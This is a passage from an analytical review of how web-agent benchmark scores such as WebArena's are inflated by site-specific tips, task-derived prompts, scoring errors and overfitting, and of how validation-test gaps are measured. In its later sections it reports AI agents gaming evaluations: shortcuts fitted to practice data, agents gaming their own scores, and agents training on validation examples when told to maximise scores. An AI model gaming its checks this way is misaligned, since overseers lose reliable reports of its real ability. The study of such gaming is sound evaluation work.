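SteP's developers evaluated the agent on 804 of WebArena's 812 tasks, leaving out eight for reasons Kapoor and colleagues call unclear. The omission could have changed the score only slightly. SteP's 35.8% on 804 tasks is 288 successes, so its score on the full benchmark would have been between 35.5%, if it had failed all eight missing tasks, and 36.5%, if it had completed them all.

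Some of SteP's failures were counted as successes, which raised its score. Kapoor and colleagues found these errors in log files from SteP's developers but don't say how many there were. In their example, a run of the Pittsburgh task above, the agent reached the right form and filled it in, but the forum refused the post and showed a message telling the user to wait. The model correctly concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped after 12 actions, but the log records the task as a success.

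The refusal came from the forum's rate limit, which according to ASAPP Research is three posts an hour. An agent that works through the posting tasks one after another soon reaches it. The limit affected 30 of the 129 tasks that involve the forum. By itself, it lowers the score, because an agent can do everything right and still fail. If SteP would otherwise have completed all 30, the loss would be 3.7 points. But in the Pittsburgh run, the scoring error cancelled the effect of the rate limit. Without a count of such cases, it is unknown whether the two problems together raise or lower the score.

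The forum's rate limit also affected the original WebArena agent, but on only two of its 129 tasks, perhaps because a weaker agent seldom gets as far as submitting a post. A fault in the automatic login made the agent fail some forum tasks without warning, which lowered the baseline and made SteP's advantage look larger.

SteP's developers later ran the agent on all 812 tasks and reported 33.5%, the figure that Oyamada and colleagues use in their comparison. ASAPP Research's instructions now include a 21-minute pause before every forum task. For the 106 tasks that use only the forum, the pauses add up to about 37 hours, which helps explain why a developer might skip them. The later run used a newer version of the benchmark's code and apparently a different version of GPT-4 Turbo, and some variation between runs is normal, so the drop from 35.8% to 33.5% doesn't measure the effect of the three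 faults. The 2025 journal version of Kapoor and colleagues' paper still cites 35.8%.

### What SteP's developers set out to do

SteP's developers wanted to show that an agent can combine small policies to carry out larger tasks. Writing policies for tasks known in advance makes sense for that purpose and doesn't mean that they cheated. Kapoor and colleagues describe the goals of SteP's developers as "orthogonal" to those of the benchmark's developers and say that the design choices make sense from that perspective. The first limitation Sodhi and colleagues list is that, for any new domain, someone who knows the domain has to identify the common subtasks and write a prompt for each.

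The SteP paper's other experiments support combining policies. On 45 tasks from MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small, simplified web pages, SteP used ten demonstrations from six tasks and completed 96%. A single prompt with fewer examples completed 72%. SteP also searched for flights on three live airline websites with demonstrations from only one, JetBlue, and reportedly handled the other two as well. That was a narrow task with ten runs per site, but it suggests that the stack itself isn't tied to one website. The same can't be said of the WebArena policies, because many of their instructions describe particular menus and addresses.

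Kapoor and colleagues place the main responsibility on benchmark designers. Developers can take shortcuts without meaning to, and designing a benchmark that prevents them is much easier than checking every submitted agent. This seems right for new benchmarks. WebArena's tasks were already public, though, and readers of a leaderboard that ranks agents by success rate alone cannot tell which agents have hand-written site instructions.

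SteP's score of 35.8% shows that a GPT-4 agent could complete about a third of WebArena with instructions written for the benchmark's sites and kinds of task. That is useful to a business with a fixed set of routine tasks, provided it is willing to write its own policies and revise them when its website changes. The score is much weaker evidence of how many tasks SteP would complete on websites its developers had never seen. A company choosing an agent from the leaderboard could easily mistake the score for that share, and could also expect SteP to keep its 10-point lead on the company's own site.

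## Developing an agent by fixing its failures on the benchmark

SteP's developers studied WebArena's templates and wrote policies for them. Most developers are less deliberate: they run the agent on some tasks, read the records of its failures, change the scaffold and run the tasks again. This is ordinary debugging, and skipping it would produce a worse agent. On WebArena, though, the failures come from the same tasks as the published score, so each fix can add information about those tasks to the agent.

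### What a fix carries with it

Suppose an agent fails to find the store's best-selling product of 2022 because it tries to add up hundreds of orders by hand. The developer could tell it to look for a reports page before doing long calculations, which would be good advice on many websites, or tell it which menu in this store's back office leads to the report. Either fix raises the score by the same amount, but the instruction about the menu is quicker to write and more likely to work on the next run.

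Even general advice depends on which failures the developer saw. Teams usually work first on the problems that cause the most failed tasks, so the agent gets better at whatever is common in WebArena. For example, agents start WebArena tasks already logged in, so developers will see few login failures and have little reason to improve how an agent logs in.

Browser Use, which sells browser agents, automated the loop by letting an AI system propose and test changes to its agent on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. Browser Use's *Online Mind2Web benchmark* says that the loop naturally tends "to overfit on single tasks" and that most of the time spent merging its changes went into rejecting task-specific solutions. The company therefore showed the loop only training tasks and tested the agent on others. It also reports improvements on older datasets but gives no figures.

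Luck can also make a useless change look like a fix. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the French company H that completes 69.6% of WebArena's tasks in one attempt. With ten attempts per task, it completes 84.9% at least once. So the agent sometimes completes about half of the tasks it fails in a typical run, with no change to the agent. A developer who edits a prompt and reruns only the failures will see some of them pass even if the edit did nothing. Rerunning the successes as well helps correct for this, because some of those will now fail.

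### CUGA and its growing samples

Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, give an unusually detailed account of this kind of development. Their agent, IBM's CUGA, completed 61.7% of WebArena's tasks. Because full runs were slow, they began with a small sample of tasks and enlarged it as the agent improved:

| Tasks in the sample | Coverage | Versions of CUGA run on it |
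|---|---|---|
| 22 | a few templates per site | 1 |
| 44 | a broader selection | 1 and 2 |
| 90 | half of the templates | 2 and 3 |
| 190 | all templates | 3 and 4 |
| 812 | the full benchmark | 4 and 5 |

Marreed and colleagues first ran each new version on the sample whose failures it was supposed to fix, which they call a validation. If the fixes worked, they tested the same version on a larger sample, read the new failures and started on the next version. Their software listed which tasks had changed from failure to success and which had changed from success to failure.

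The simplest version, which planned, acted and looked at the result in a loop, completed 15% of the smallest sample. It lost track of long tasks and had trouble with lists and with moving information between sites. The team then had one component divide each task into subtasks and others carry out the individual steps. They report 37.8% on the 44-task sample. This version often failed because it couldn't carry out an action it had correctly chosen, such as selecting an item from a dropdown menu, or because a pop-up covered the page. In response, the team added screenshots, immediate feedback after each action and a separate component for extracting information.

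These early scores are rough. With 44 tasks, the standard error is more than 7 points, and 37.8% isn't a whole number of successes out of 44 (it would fit 17 out of 45). But the changes seem useful well beyond WebArena, since pop-ups and awkward menus are common on the web.

Later changes added more knowledge of particular sites. One component explores each new site and builds something like a site map, which the agent consults when planning. Another rewrites unclear instructions. The site map raises little concern about overfitting, because the component can build one for any site without seeing any tasks. The rewriting is harder to judge, because WebArena's instructions are sometimes vague while its checkers accept only one reading. Tuning the rewriting on failures could teach the agent which reading the checkers accept. Marreed and colleagues don't report how much either component improved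 the results.

### Which of CUGA's scores are closest to a test

When the team expanded version 2's evaluation from 44 tasks to 90, they had not yet read any failures on the added tasks, so they could not have designed version 2 to fix them. Its success rate on the added tasks would have been close to a real test result. After the team read the failures and built version 3, a second run on the same 90 tasks mostly measured whether the fixes worked.

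Marreed and colleagues give scores only for whole samples, however, and the larger samples apparently include the earlier tasks. The old tasks then hide part of any difference:

drop in score = share of added tasks × (success rate on old tasks − success rate on added tasks)

If the samples were nested in this way, a 2-point drop on moving to the larger sample would correspond to these gaps:

| Move | Added tasks | Added tasks' share of the larger sample | Gap between old and added tasks |
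|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 44 | 22 | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 44 to 90 | 46 | 51% | 3.9 points |
| 90 to 190 | 100 | 53% | 3.8 points |
| 190 to 812 | 622 | 77% | 2.6 points |

The score did fall on some of these moves. Marreed and colleagues plot all nine runs but give no values, and they describe the falls only as a "slight reduction". They attribute the falls to small samples that didn't capture the benchmark's full complexity. That is plausible, but overfitting to the old tasks would look the same, and so would chance. For an agent that completes half of its tasks, the standard error is 3.6 points even on 190 tasks. The falls therefore don't establish overfitting, and their small size suggests that most of CUGA's progress carried over to the added tasks.

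The move from 90 to 190 tasks tested CUGA on new kinds of work better than the later move from 190 to 812, because half of the templates in the 190-task sample were new to the team. That sample already covered every template. Marreed and colleagues evidently count 190 templates, where Zhou and colleagues counted 241 when they built WebArena, so the sample probably has one task from each. By the time the team ran version 4 on the full benchmark, they had seen an example of every kind of task in it. Although the full run added 622 tasks, it tested whether CUGA could repeat familiar work with different names and dates.

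The team ran version 4 on all 812 tasks, made further changes after seeing its failures, and then ran the final version, version 5, on all 812 again. The published 61.7% is almost certainly version 5's score, and no task was new to the team by then. Version 4's first full score would be a better estimate of how CUGA does on tasks its developers haven't read. It would still be a little too high because of the shared templates, and a little too low for the finished agent because some of version 5's improvements must be real. The team had this score and could have published it next to the final one without any further runs.

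### ColorBrowserAgent's 52 tips

*ColorBrowserAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the phone maker OPPO and Shanghai Jiao Tong University that completes 71.2% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-5. One component keeps a running summary of the task so that the agent doesn't lose track of its progress. Another carries out the actions, using stored written tips about each site.

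People write the tips after failures. While a basic version of the agent works, simple rules flag signs of trouble, such as repeatedly cycling through the same pages, and a vision-language model flags subtler ones, such as search results that don't fit the query. A human expert then examines the screenshot and recent actions and writes a short instruction, which the agent receives on later visits to the site. The team collected 52 tips this way and froze them before the scored run, during which nobody helped the agent.

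If the tips came from the scored tasks, those tasks aren't new to the agent, even with the tips frozen. The paper is unclear about whether they did. In their pseudocode, Zhou, Wang and colleagues separate the training tasks used to write tips from the test tasks, but they don't describe dividing WebArena this way. They write that the basic agent ran on WebArena tasks and count the 52 tips as coming from WebArena failures, and their final score covers all 812 tasks. Unless they also wrote their own tasks, which they don't mention, the tips came from tasks that count towards the 71.2%.

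Some of the tips leave little doubt that whoever wrote them knew how the checkers for particular tasks work. One of the printed shopping tips applies only to questions about Nintendo Switch game cards. It has the agent return to the chosen product's page before finishing, because "the benchmark evaluates using the page you are on for the Nintendo task". According to another, the benchmark checks the address of the page when the task is to show products under a certain price.

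Other tips are older than ColorBrowserAgent. Four of the shopping tips and the tip in the paper's main example appear almost word for word in OpenAI's notes on its own WebArena run, *CUA eval extra information* (2025). In that example, the agent fails to add the colour brown to a sweatshirt in the store's back office, then succeeds once a tip directs it to a button called "Edit Configurations". At least these tips probably came from OpenAI's notes rather than from ColorBrowserAgent's failures, and they had already been used once on WebArena.

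The code's documentation leaves it unclear where the tips came from. According to the code page, MadeAgents' *ColorBrowserAgent* (2025), the tips for each site are in a separate file, and a setting turns them on. One sample tip is about which answers the checker accepts: the agent should return a product category such as "books" instead of product names. The setting makes it easy to measure what the tips contribute by running the agent with and without them.

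Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite:

| | Without the running summary | With the running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Without tips | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| With tips | 68.8% | 72.6% |

Removing the tips from the full agent lowered its score by 7.2 points, or about 12 tasks. If the two versions got different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of this difference is about 3.4 points, so the tips probably helped. Removing them from the agent without the running summary lowered the score by a similar amount, which also suggests that they helped.

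The 7.2-point difference includes every effect of the tips on tasks that the team may have used to write them, so it isn't a measure of overfitting. Knowing where the store keeps its product settings would help with many other jobs in that store, while the Nintendo tip would help with almost none. The team could have separated these two effects by writing tips from failures on some templates and scoring the agent on the others. The agent completed 65.4% of the tasks without the tips, so most of its success doesn't depend on them. It also completes 47.4% of WebChoreArena's new tasks on the same sites, although that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the tips either.

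The team adapted the agent to WebArena in other ways. For frequent searches, the agent builds the address of the results page directly instead of typing into the search box, much as SteP did for user profiles. For map tasks, the team used the live OpenStreetMap service because search on WebArena's own map was limited. The change may well be sensible, but it means ColorBrowserAgent's 55.9% on the map tasks isn't strictly comparable with scores from the original site.

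### Prompts for each website

The OpenAI notes that contain some of the same tips as ColorBrowserAgent describe how OpenAI tested the agent behind Operator. For WebArena, OpenAI used "per website prompts inspired by the step paper", meaning SteP. The prompts were meant to supply missing knowledge of the sites and explain what form the answers should take. The agent completed 58.1% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Computer Using Agent*.

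OpenAI's notes print a prompt for each of five sites. The instructions include:

- on the forum, go to the address with "/user/" and the person's name to see someone's posts
- on GitLab, your username is "byteblaze", and a task that mentions the branch "main" often means "master"
- on the map, look for little-known places in Pittsburgh, and write distances as "5km" with no space
- in the shop, treat an order marked "processing" as out for delivery
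- on every site, answer "N/A" if the task is impossible, but give 0 if the answer to a counting question is zero

The forum instruction is the same shortcut that Kapoor and colleagues criticised in SteP. The username is harmless, since any real user would know their own. The advice about Pittsburgh is close to benchmark-specific knowledge, because many of WebArena's map tasks are set around the university where it was developed.

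Some rules about answer format only correct unfairly low scores. If a checker rejects "5 km" because it requires "5km", an agent that found the right distance gets no credit. It therefore seems reasonable for cotomi Act to keep hints about answer format while leaving out hints about the sites. Telling the agent that some tasks may be impossible does more than fix the format, but it doesn't always help. A similar instruction made the original GPT-4 agent give up too often.

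OpenAI's notes don't include a WebArena score without the prompts, so the prompts' effect is unknown. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, OpenAI gave the agent only the question, and it completed 87.0% of the tasks. The agent could therefore use websites without tips, but WebVoyager's tasks are different, so the result doesn't indicate what the agent would have scored on WebArena without them.

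Andreux and colleagues gave their agent, Surfer 2, short prompts for each category of WebArena task, which they describe as "loosely inspired by" OpenAI's. They stress that Surfer 2 reached its scores without task-specific fine-tuning, but this claim is about the models' weights and doesn't rule out writing prompts for the benchmark. They also ran experiments to choose the models and components for each benchmark.

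Andreux and colleagues found that small changes in wording moved accuracy by 5% to 10%, about as much as all of ColorBrowserAgent's tips together. A team can therefore raise its score a lot by trying several wordings on the scored tasks and keeping the best one, though some of that gain can come from picking a version that scored well by chance.

### Learning during the test

The agent in *Agent Workflow Memory* picks up knowledge of the sites with no human help. It works through the tasks of each website one after another and does the following for each:

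1. It attempts the task with the routines already in its memory.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. The agent doesn't see the benchmark's own verdict.
3. If the judgment is favourable, the agent extracts reusable routines, replacing details such as "dry cat food" with a blank for any product name.
4. It adds the routines to its memory for that website and moves on.

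On the map tasks, for example, the agent learned to find a place by its name and later built on this routine to look up a place's zip code. Most of the improvement on these tasks came within the first 40 or so.

This is much less of a problem than writing tips from the tasks and then scoring the agent on them, because the agent attempts each task before it can learn anything from it. The score fairly measures something slightly unusual, which is how well an agent does over its first hundred or two hundred jobs on a website if it learns as it goes. The problem would return if someone reran the same tasks with the finished memory.

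Wang and colleagues also ran a comparable agent without the memory, which completed 15.0% of the full benchmark and 20.5% of the subset of about 200 tasks with one task per template. The memory added 20.5 points on the full benchmark but only 12.7 on the subset, which suggests that shared templates account for part of the gain. The templates' effect may be smaller than this difference, because the results for individual sites average about 19%, not 15.0%, for the agent without the memory, and because a shorter sequence of tasks gives the agent with the memory fewer chances to learn. The gain of 12.7 points on the subset is still good evidence that the routines are useful beyond the templates they came from.

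Later work has continued in this direction. *Agent Workflow Memory* keeps a separate memory for each website. *SkillAny* (2026), which also has agents learn skills as they work, goes further by excluding tasks that span several sites, which leaves 764 tasks. The agent can reuse a skill only on the site where it learned it.

### Training on tasks from the same templates

Developers can also put knowledge of the tasks into a model's weights. *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages in a form that an agent can use more easily. It uses some WebArena tasks for training and 165 others for evaluation.

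Many of the evaluation tasks closely resemble training tasks, though. The paper counts 190 templates, as the CUGA team does, and 117 of the 165 evaluation tasks share a template with a training task. The other 48 come from templates that the model never saw in training. If a model has been trained to find the best-selling product of 2022, it can find the top three of 2023 by following the same steps with different numbers.

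An overall score on such a split mostly reflects the familiar templates, because they make up 71% of the tasks. If a model completed 60% of the tasks from familiar templates and 40% of the rest, its overall score would be 54%. The paper therefore treats the two groups as separate categories in its experiments on generalisation. Other developers who train on WebArena tasks could easily do the same, since each task's configuration file includes its template. The problem doesn't arise on *WebArena-Pro*, where each of the 300 tasks has its own template.

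### From a single checker to any website

How much these practices inflate a score depends largely on how specific the added knowledge is. From the most specific to the most general:

| What the agent gains | Example | Where it would still help |
|---|---|---|
| how one task's checker works | ColorBrowserAgent's tip about game cards | on that task |
| the answer format that checkers expect | OpenAI's rule to write "5km" without a space | on WebArena |
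| practice with a template | training on other questions about best-selling products | on similar tasks on the same site |
| facts and routines for a site | OpenAI's menu tips, Agent Workflow Memory's routines, CUGA's site map | on many tasks on the same site |
| general skill with web pages | CUGA's feedback after each action | on most websites |

Most agents combine several of these. ColorBrowserAgent uses tips, which belong at the top of the table, and a running summary, which belongs at the bottom. Surfer 2's category prompts probably fall in the middle, depending on their wording. Most of the changes the CUGA team describes are general, so CUGA's 61.7% may well be less inflated than one would expect for an agent developed on the scored tasks.

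There is a good case that learning a site is legitimate. A company that wants an agent to manage its online store will use it on that store every day. New employees learn in their first week where the reports are and what "processing" means, and nobody would call that cheating. The agent also doesn't need to learn much, as 52 short tips were enough for all of ColorBrowserAgent's work on WebArena. In the conference version of the paper, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that the agent raised user satisfaction in a commercial product by a relative 19.3%. Some tips would also help on other companies' sites, because WebArena's sites run on widely used open-source software. A developer who wants to show that an agent can learn a site has few alternatives to the public tasks, since WebArena comes with no others.

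This argument works for facts about a site, but not for facts about the benchmark's checkers, which a company's customers will never encounter. It also doesn't justify scoring the agent on the tasks that produced the tips. A company that wrote tips from January's failures would want to know how the agent handles February's work, some of which will involve menus that no tip covers. On WebArena, developers write the tips from the same 812 tasks that they use to score the agent.

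## Measuring and reading a gap between validation and test scores

If a developer holds out some WebArena tasks and the agent scores lower on them than on the tuning tasks, the gap suggests overfitting. But the score would also be lower if the held-out tasks were harder or their checker stricter, and with a few hundred tasks, chance alone can produce a sizeable gap.

### The gap and its standard error

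The validation-test gap is v − t, where v is the success rate on n₁ validation tasks and t the success rate on n₂ test tasks. Since the two sets contain different tasks, luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other, and their variances add up:

standard error of the gap = √(v(1 − v) / n₁ + t(1 − t) / n₂)

An agent that completes 60% of 400 validation tasks and 50% of 400 test tasks has a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 3.5. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from about 3 to 17 points. The smaller set limits the precision. With 800 validation tasks and 100 test tasks, the standard error is 5.3 points, and adding more validation tasks would not bring it below 5.0.

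The formula assumes independent tasks. If several tasks share a template, each of the two terms needs its own design effect.

Running the finished agent on the validation tasks again splits the gap into two parts:

gap = (published validation score − rerun score) + (rerun score − test score)

The first part is luck in the published run, including any winner's curse. The second part is everything that remains in a rerun, including the effect of prompts that fit these particular tasks and any difference between the two task sets. Averaging several reruns gives a more precise estimate of both parts.

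### Causes other than overfitting

*FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of AI research agents, interprets a positive gap as overfitting to the validation feedback and a negative gap as a sign of a harder test set. The second reading looks backwards, since harder test tasks would normally lower the test score and make the gap positive. The sign of the gap therefore can't separate the two explanations. There are at least four ways to get a gap without any overfitting:

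- The test tasks may simply be harder, as Recht and colleagues think their new image sets were.
- The test tasks may differ on purpose. One engineering task asks for a method that detects faulty bearings on machines missing from the development data. A drop on the new machines is expected.
- The grading may differ. If someone repairs the checkers for the validation tasks but not those for the test tasks, the agent will lose more correct answers on the test.
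- The agent's results may vary from run to run. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 desktop tasks and got an average score of 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. With the same variation on a second set of tasks, the gap between two single runs would vary by about 2.5 points.

### Subtracting the gap of a reference agent

A second agent can help to remove the difference in difficulty. This reference agent should attempt the same validation and test tasks under the same checkers, but nobody should have tuned it on the validation tasks. Then, roughly:

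- tuned agent's gap = difference in difficulty + overfitting + luck
- reference agent's gap = difference in difficulty + luck

The excess gap is the tuned agent's drop in score from validation to test minus the reference agent's drop, and it consists of overfitting and some luck. It also equals the tuned agent's lead over the reference on the validation set minus its lead on the test set.

Suppose the tuned agent falls from 60% on the validation set to 50% on the test set, while the reference falls from 45% to 39%. The excess gap is 10 − 6 = 4 points. The tuned agent's lead over the reference shrinks by the same 4 points, from 15 on the validation set to 11 on the test set.

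Both agents attempt the same tasks, so some of the chance variation in their scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If they get different results on a share d of n tasks and one leads by δ, the standard error of the lead is √((d − δ²) / n). With 400 tasks in each set and different results on a quarter of them, the excess gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 under the formula for unrelated agents. In this example, the 10-point gap is almost certainly real, but the 4 points left after the correction could easily be due to chance.

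The correction only works if the difference in difficulty lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points, which becomes less likely the further apart their success rates are. An agent that completes 5% of the validation tasks, for example, can't lose the 6 points that the reference lost in falling from 45% to 39%. If harder tasks instead reduce every agent's success by the same proportion, the reference's fall predicts a fall from 60% to 52% for the tuned agent, and the excess is only 2 points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Recht and colleagues, the more accurate models lost fewer points on the new images, so a weak reference would have overstated the effect of the difference in difficulty on a strong model.

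A good reference is an agent of about the same strength as the tuned agent, ideally an earlier version of it. For ColorBrowserAgent, a natural choice would be the same agent without its 52 tips. The excess gap would then be the tips' gain on the tasks used to write them minus their gain on new tasks.

### A reversal on ALFRED

A gap can be hard to interpret even with other models for comparison, as one early experiment shows. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms. An agent receives written instructions, such as to put a chilled pan on the counter, and must move around the room and handle objects to carry them out. ALFRED has separate validation and test sets for "seen" rooms, which also appear in the training data, and "unseen" rooms, which don't. The correct action sequences for the test sets are private, and a server scores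 at most one submission a week from each account.

Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, trained a model called VAM for this benchmark. At each step, VAM looks ahead, left, right, up and down, and scores each possible action against the matching view. Another component estimates whether the next step should be to move or to handle an object. The team used the validation sets to compare network variants, numbers of layers and lengths of training. The basic network completed 4.7% of the tasks in unseen validation rooms. Adding the wider view raised this to 9.3%, matching actions to views raised it to 11.8%, and adding the last component raised it to 13.8%.

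Kim and colleagues then submitted the version with the best score in unseen validation rooms to the test server. They compared it with ABP and LWIT, two earlier models that also combine several views:

| Model | Rooms | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAM | unseen | 13.8% | 8.57% | 5.2 points |
| ABP | unseen | 12.55% | 15.43% | −2.9 points |
| LWIT | unseen | 9.70% | 8.37% | 1.3 points |
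| VAM | seen | 40.9% | 35.42% | 5.5 points |
| ABP | seen | 42.93% | 44.55% | −1.6 points |
| LWIT | seen | 33.70% | 29.16% | 4.5 points |

In unseen rooms, VAM led ABP by 1.25 points on the validation set and trailed it by 6.86 on the test set. The gaps between their validation and test scores differ by 5.23 − (−2.88), or about 8.1 points. Kim and colleagues suspect that they chose a design and settings that suited the particular look of the validation rooms. They also think such reversals are common but rarely published, because most teams would keep changing the model until the test result improved.

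The validation lead was never very solid. It amounts to about 10 of 821 tasks, although Kim and colleagues describe it as large. They also found that success rates varied by 3 points when they trained the same type of model with different random seeds (the random starting values for training). The 8.1-point reversal is 2.7 times as large, but that doesn't rule out seed luck, because the reversal combines four scores from two trained models. If 3 points is the standard deviation of each score and the scores vary independently, the reversal has a standard deviation of 6 points, and 8.1 isn't remarkable. If 3 points is the whole range between the best and the worst seed, seeds are an unlikely explanation. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether the 3 points is a standard deviation or a range.

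The small number of rooms adds uncertainty. ALFRED has 821 unseen validation tasks and 1,529 unseen test tasks. If these were independent, the difference between the two models' gaps would have a standard error of 2.0 points. But the validation tasks take place in only four rooms and the test tasks in eight, and a room's layout may suit one model better than the other in every task set there. If this produces a correlation of only 0.05 between tasks in the same room, the design effect raises the standard error to nearly 7 points.

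Results in the seen rooms suggest that the problem is not confined to the four unseen validation rooms. The seen-room tasks are spread over 88 validation rooms and 107 test rooms, all of which appear in the training data, and VAM still lost 7.1 points relative to ABP. With LWIT as the reference, VAM's excess gap is 3.9 points in unseen rooms but only 0.9 in seen rooms. ABP seems to be the unusual model, as it did better on the test than on validation in both kinds of room. Neither ABP nor LWIT is a proper untuned reference, because their developers had access to the same validation sets.

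We can't tell from the study whether tuning caused VAM's fall, but it shows that the model that scores best on validation can lose by a wide margin on the test. Finding the cause would require training each model several times and using many more rooms. Kim and colleagues suggest ranking methods by the average of several variants instead of a single run.

VAM's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that another agent, which built a map of its surroundings, had already completed 36% of the tasks in unseen rooms. But researchers still use the same splits. *AtomTree* (2026) uses them, including the 821 tasks in four rooms, to test an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-V3.

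### Controls in OWE-Bench

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a much newer benchmark than WebArena and has a built-in comparison between validation and test scores. It contains 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. An agent works for hours with a set of provided validation cases, and its final solution runs on hidden test cases. For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues scored the solutions on both sets of cases with the same formula. A score of 0 means the solution was no better than the starting one, and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable.

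Across 14 models, the solutions scored 17.6 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, with a 95% interval of 16.0 to 19.3. The gap is clearly real, but Cole and colleagues warn that a raw gap "is not evidence of overfitting". Such a gap can also come from provided answers, a deliberate change of conditions, harder hidden cases, differences in scoring or random variation.

The gap varied widely with the kind of hidden case. It averaged 10.6 points where both sets of cases came from the same distribution, 20.9 where the provided cases came with their answers, and 23.8 where the hidden cases differed by design. Two tasks in the last group, the bearing task and one about filling cloud gaps in satellite images, had gaps of 67 and 70 points. Without them, that group's average was 9.0.

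Drawing validation and test cases from the same distribution doesn't guarantee a small gap either. The gap was about 3 points or less on five of the nine tasks of this kind, but 54 points on a task about compressing a database's history into a shorter script. One software attempt in seven passed all the provided checks but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

Cole and colleagues applied a reference correction to a task in which agents write a procedure for designing concrete buildings as cheaply as possible. The reference was the best designs known for the same buildings. They scored the provided and hidden buildings in one batch to keep the grading conditions the same. For the six models compared, the gap between provided and hidden scores was 0.107 larger for the agents than for the reference designs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.187.

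About half of the excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. Without that influence, the excess would be fairly good evidence of overfitting. The reference didn't remove the difference, apparently because size affected the agents' designs more than the best-known ones. About 0.05 remains unexplained, and if that remainder is as uncertain as the original estimate, its interval includes zero.

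The other models are also a rough reference, since they all faced the same cases. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, while the other 13 models had gaps of 10 to 22 points. Its gap exceeded their average by 18.8 points, with an interval of 8.3 to 30.0. In two tasks on reconstructing machine parts, Argon ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. Its solution to a database task contained shortcuts that depended on quirks of the practice data. Harder hidden cases can't easily explain a gap so much larger than the other models', and the shortcuts show how at least some of it arose. Because the other models may have overfitted too, the comparison only measures how much more Argon fitted the provided cases than they did.

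The gap can shrink even when an agent gets worse. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote programs that compared each reconstructed part with the original drawing or scan. When Cole and colleagues disabled these comparisons, the gap fell from 45 to 14 points on one task and from 14 to 3 on the other. But average scores on the hidden parts fell by 26 points. The comparisons had helped on both sets of parts, but more on the provided ones.

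### Noisy evaluation in AIRA2

Research agents that develop machine-learning models offer a more direct test of what causes a decline. Earlier studies found that these agents' test scores got worse when the agents searched for too long, and attributed this to overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected unreliable scoring instead. Their agent attempts past Kaggle competitions by writing many candidate solutions and building new ones from the best so far.

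They first reproduced the older set-up, in which agents split the data themselves and report their own validation scores. A mediocre solution can then win because it got an easy split or because of a bug. In one case, an agent's scoring code compared text labels with numbers and returned a perfect error of 0 whatever the model predicted. A search that uses this score will keep the faulty solution as its best candidate forever.

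For the comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the labelled data once and kept the division fixed. The agents could train on 80% of it. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, the search set, and returned only the score. The last 10%, the selection set, stayed hidden from the whole search and served only to choose the final solution. The team ran both set-ups three times or more on each of 30 competitions and measured the average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent's solution would beat:

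| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| fixed hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With standard errors of about 4 points, the change from 56.8 to 56.3 is too small to count as a clear decline, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an earlier peak followed by a fall. With fixed evaluation, the agents kept improving. They were already 16.5 points ahead after three hours, which fits unreliable scores better than gradual overfitting.

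The selection set, which the agents had not seen, provided a further check. If the agents had overfitted to the search set, choosing the final solution by its search-set score should have led to worse test results than choosing it by its selection-set score. The difference was marginal, and test results kept rising with either method. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation, not memorised data, caused the earlier declines. They add that real overfitting may still appear once agents get more computing time.

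The conclusion is convincing for these agents, though "noise" covers several faults that the new set-up fixed together, including changing splits, scoring bugs and agents gaming their own scores. A WebArena developer who publishes the luckiest of many runs has a similar problem. It makes little difference to the user whether noise or overfitting inflated a score. Developers can deal with noise by repeating runs with a reliable checker, but they need new tasks to detect a prompt that is overfitted to the old ones.

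The gap also depends on what an agent can see during development. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. When the agents received only a score for each model, validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight. The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples.

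Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the winning strategy, at most 128 tokens long, but no access to the validation data. They flagged the checkpoint if the new agent failed to match the validation result. This method caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. WebArena developers are more like the agents that could see the examples, although few developers pursue a high score by any means.

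### When a gap is evidence of overfitting

The clearest pattern in this group of studies comes from Aggarwal and colleagues. They had a coding agent search for a way to pick 32 of 107 desktop tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all 107. The agent could use six models' results, and after each attempt it received its average prediction error on those models. The researchers kept a seventh model's results for the test.

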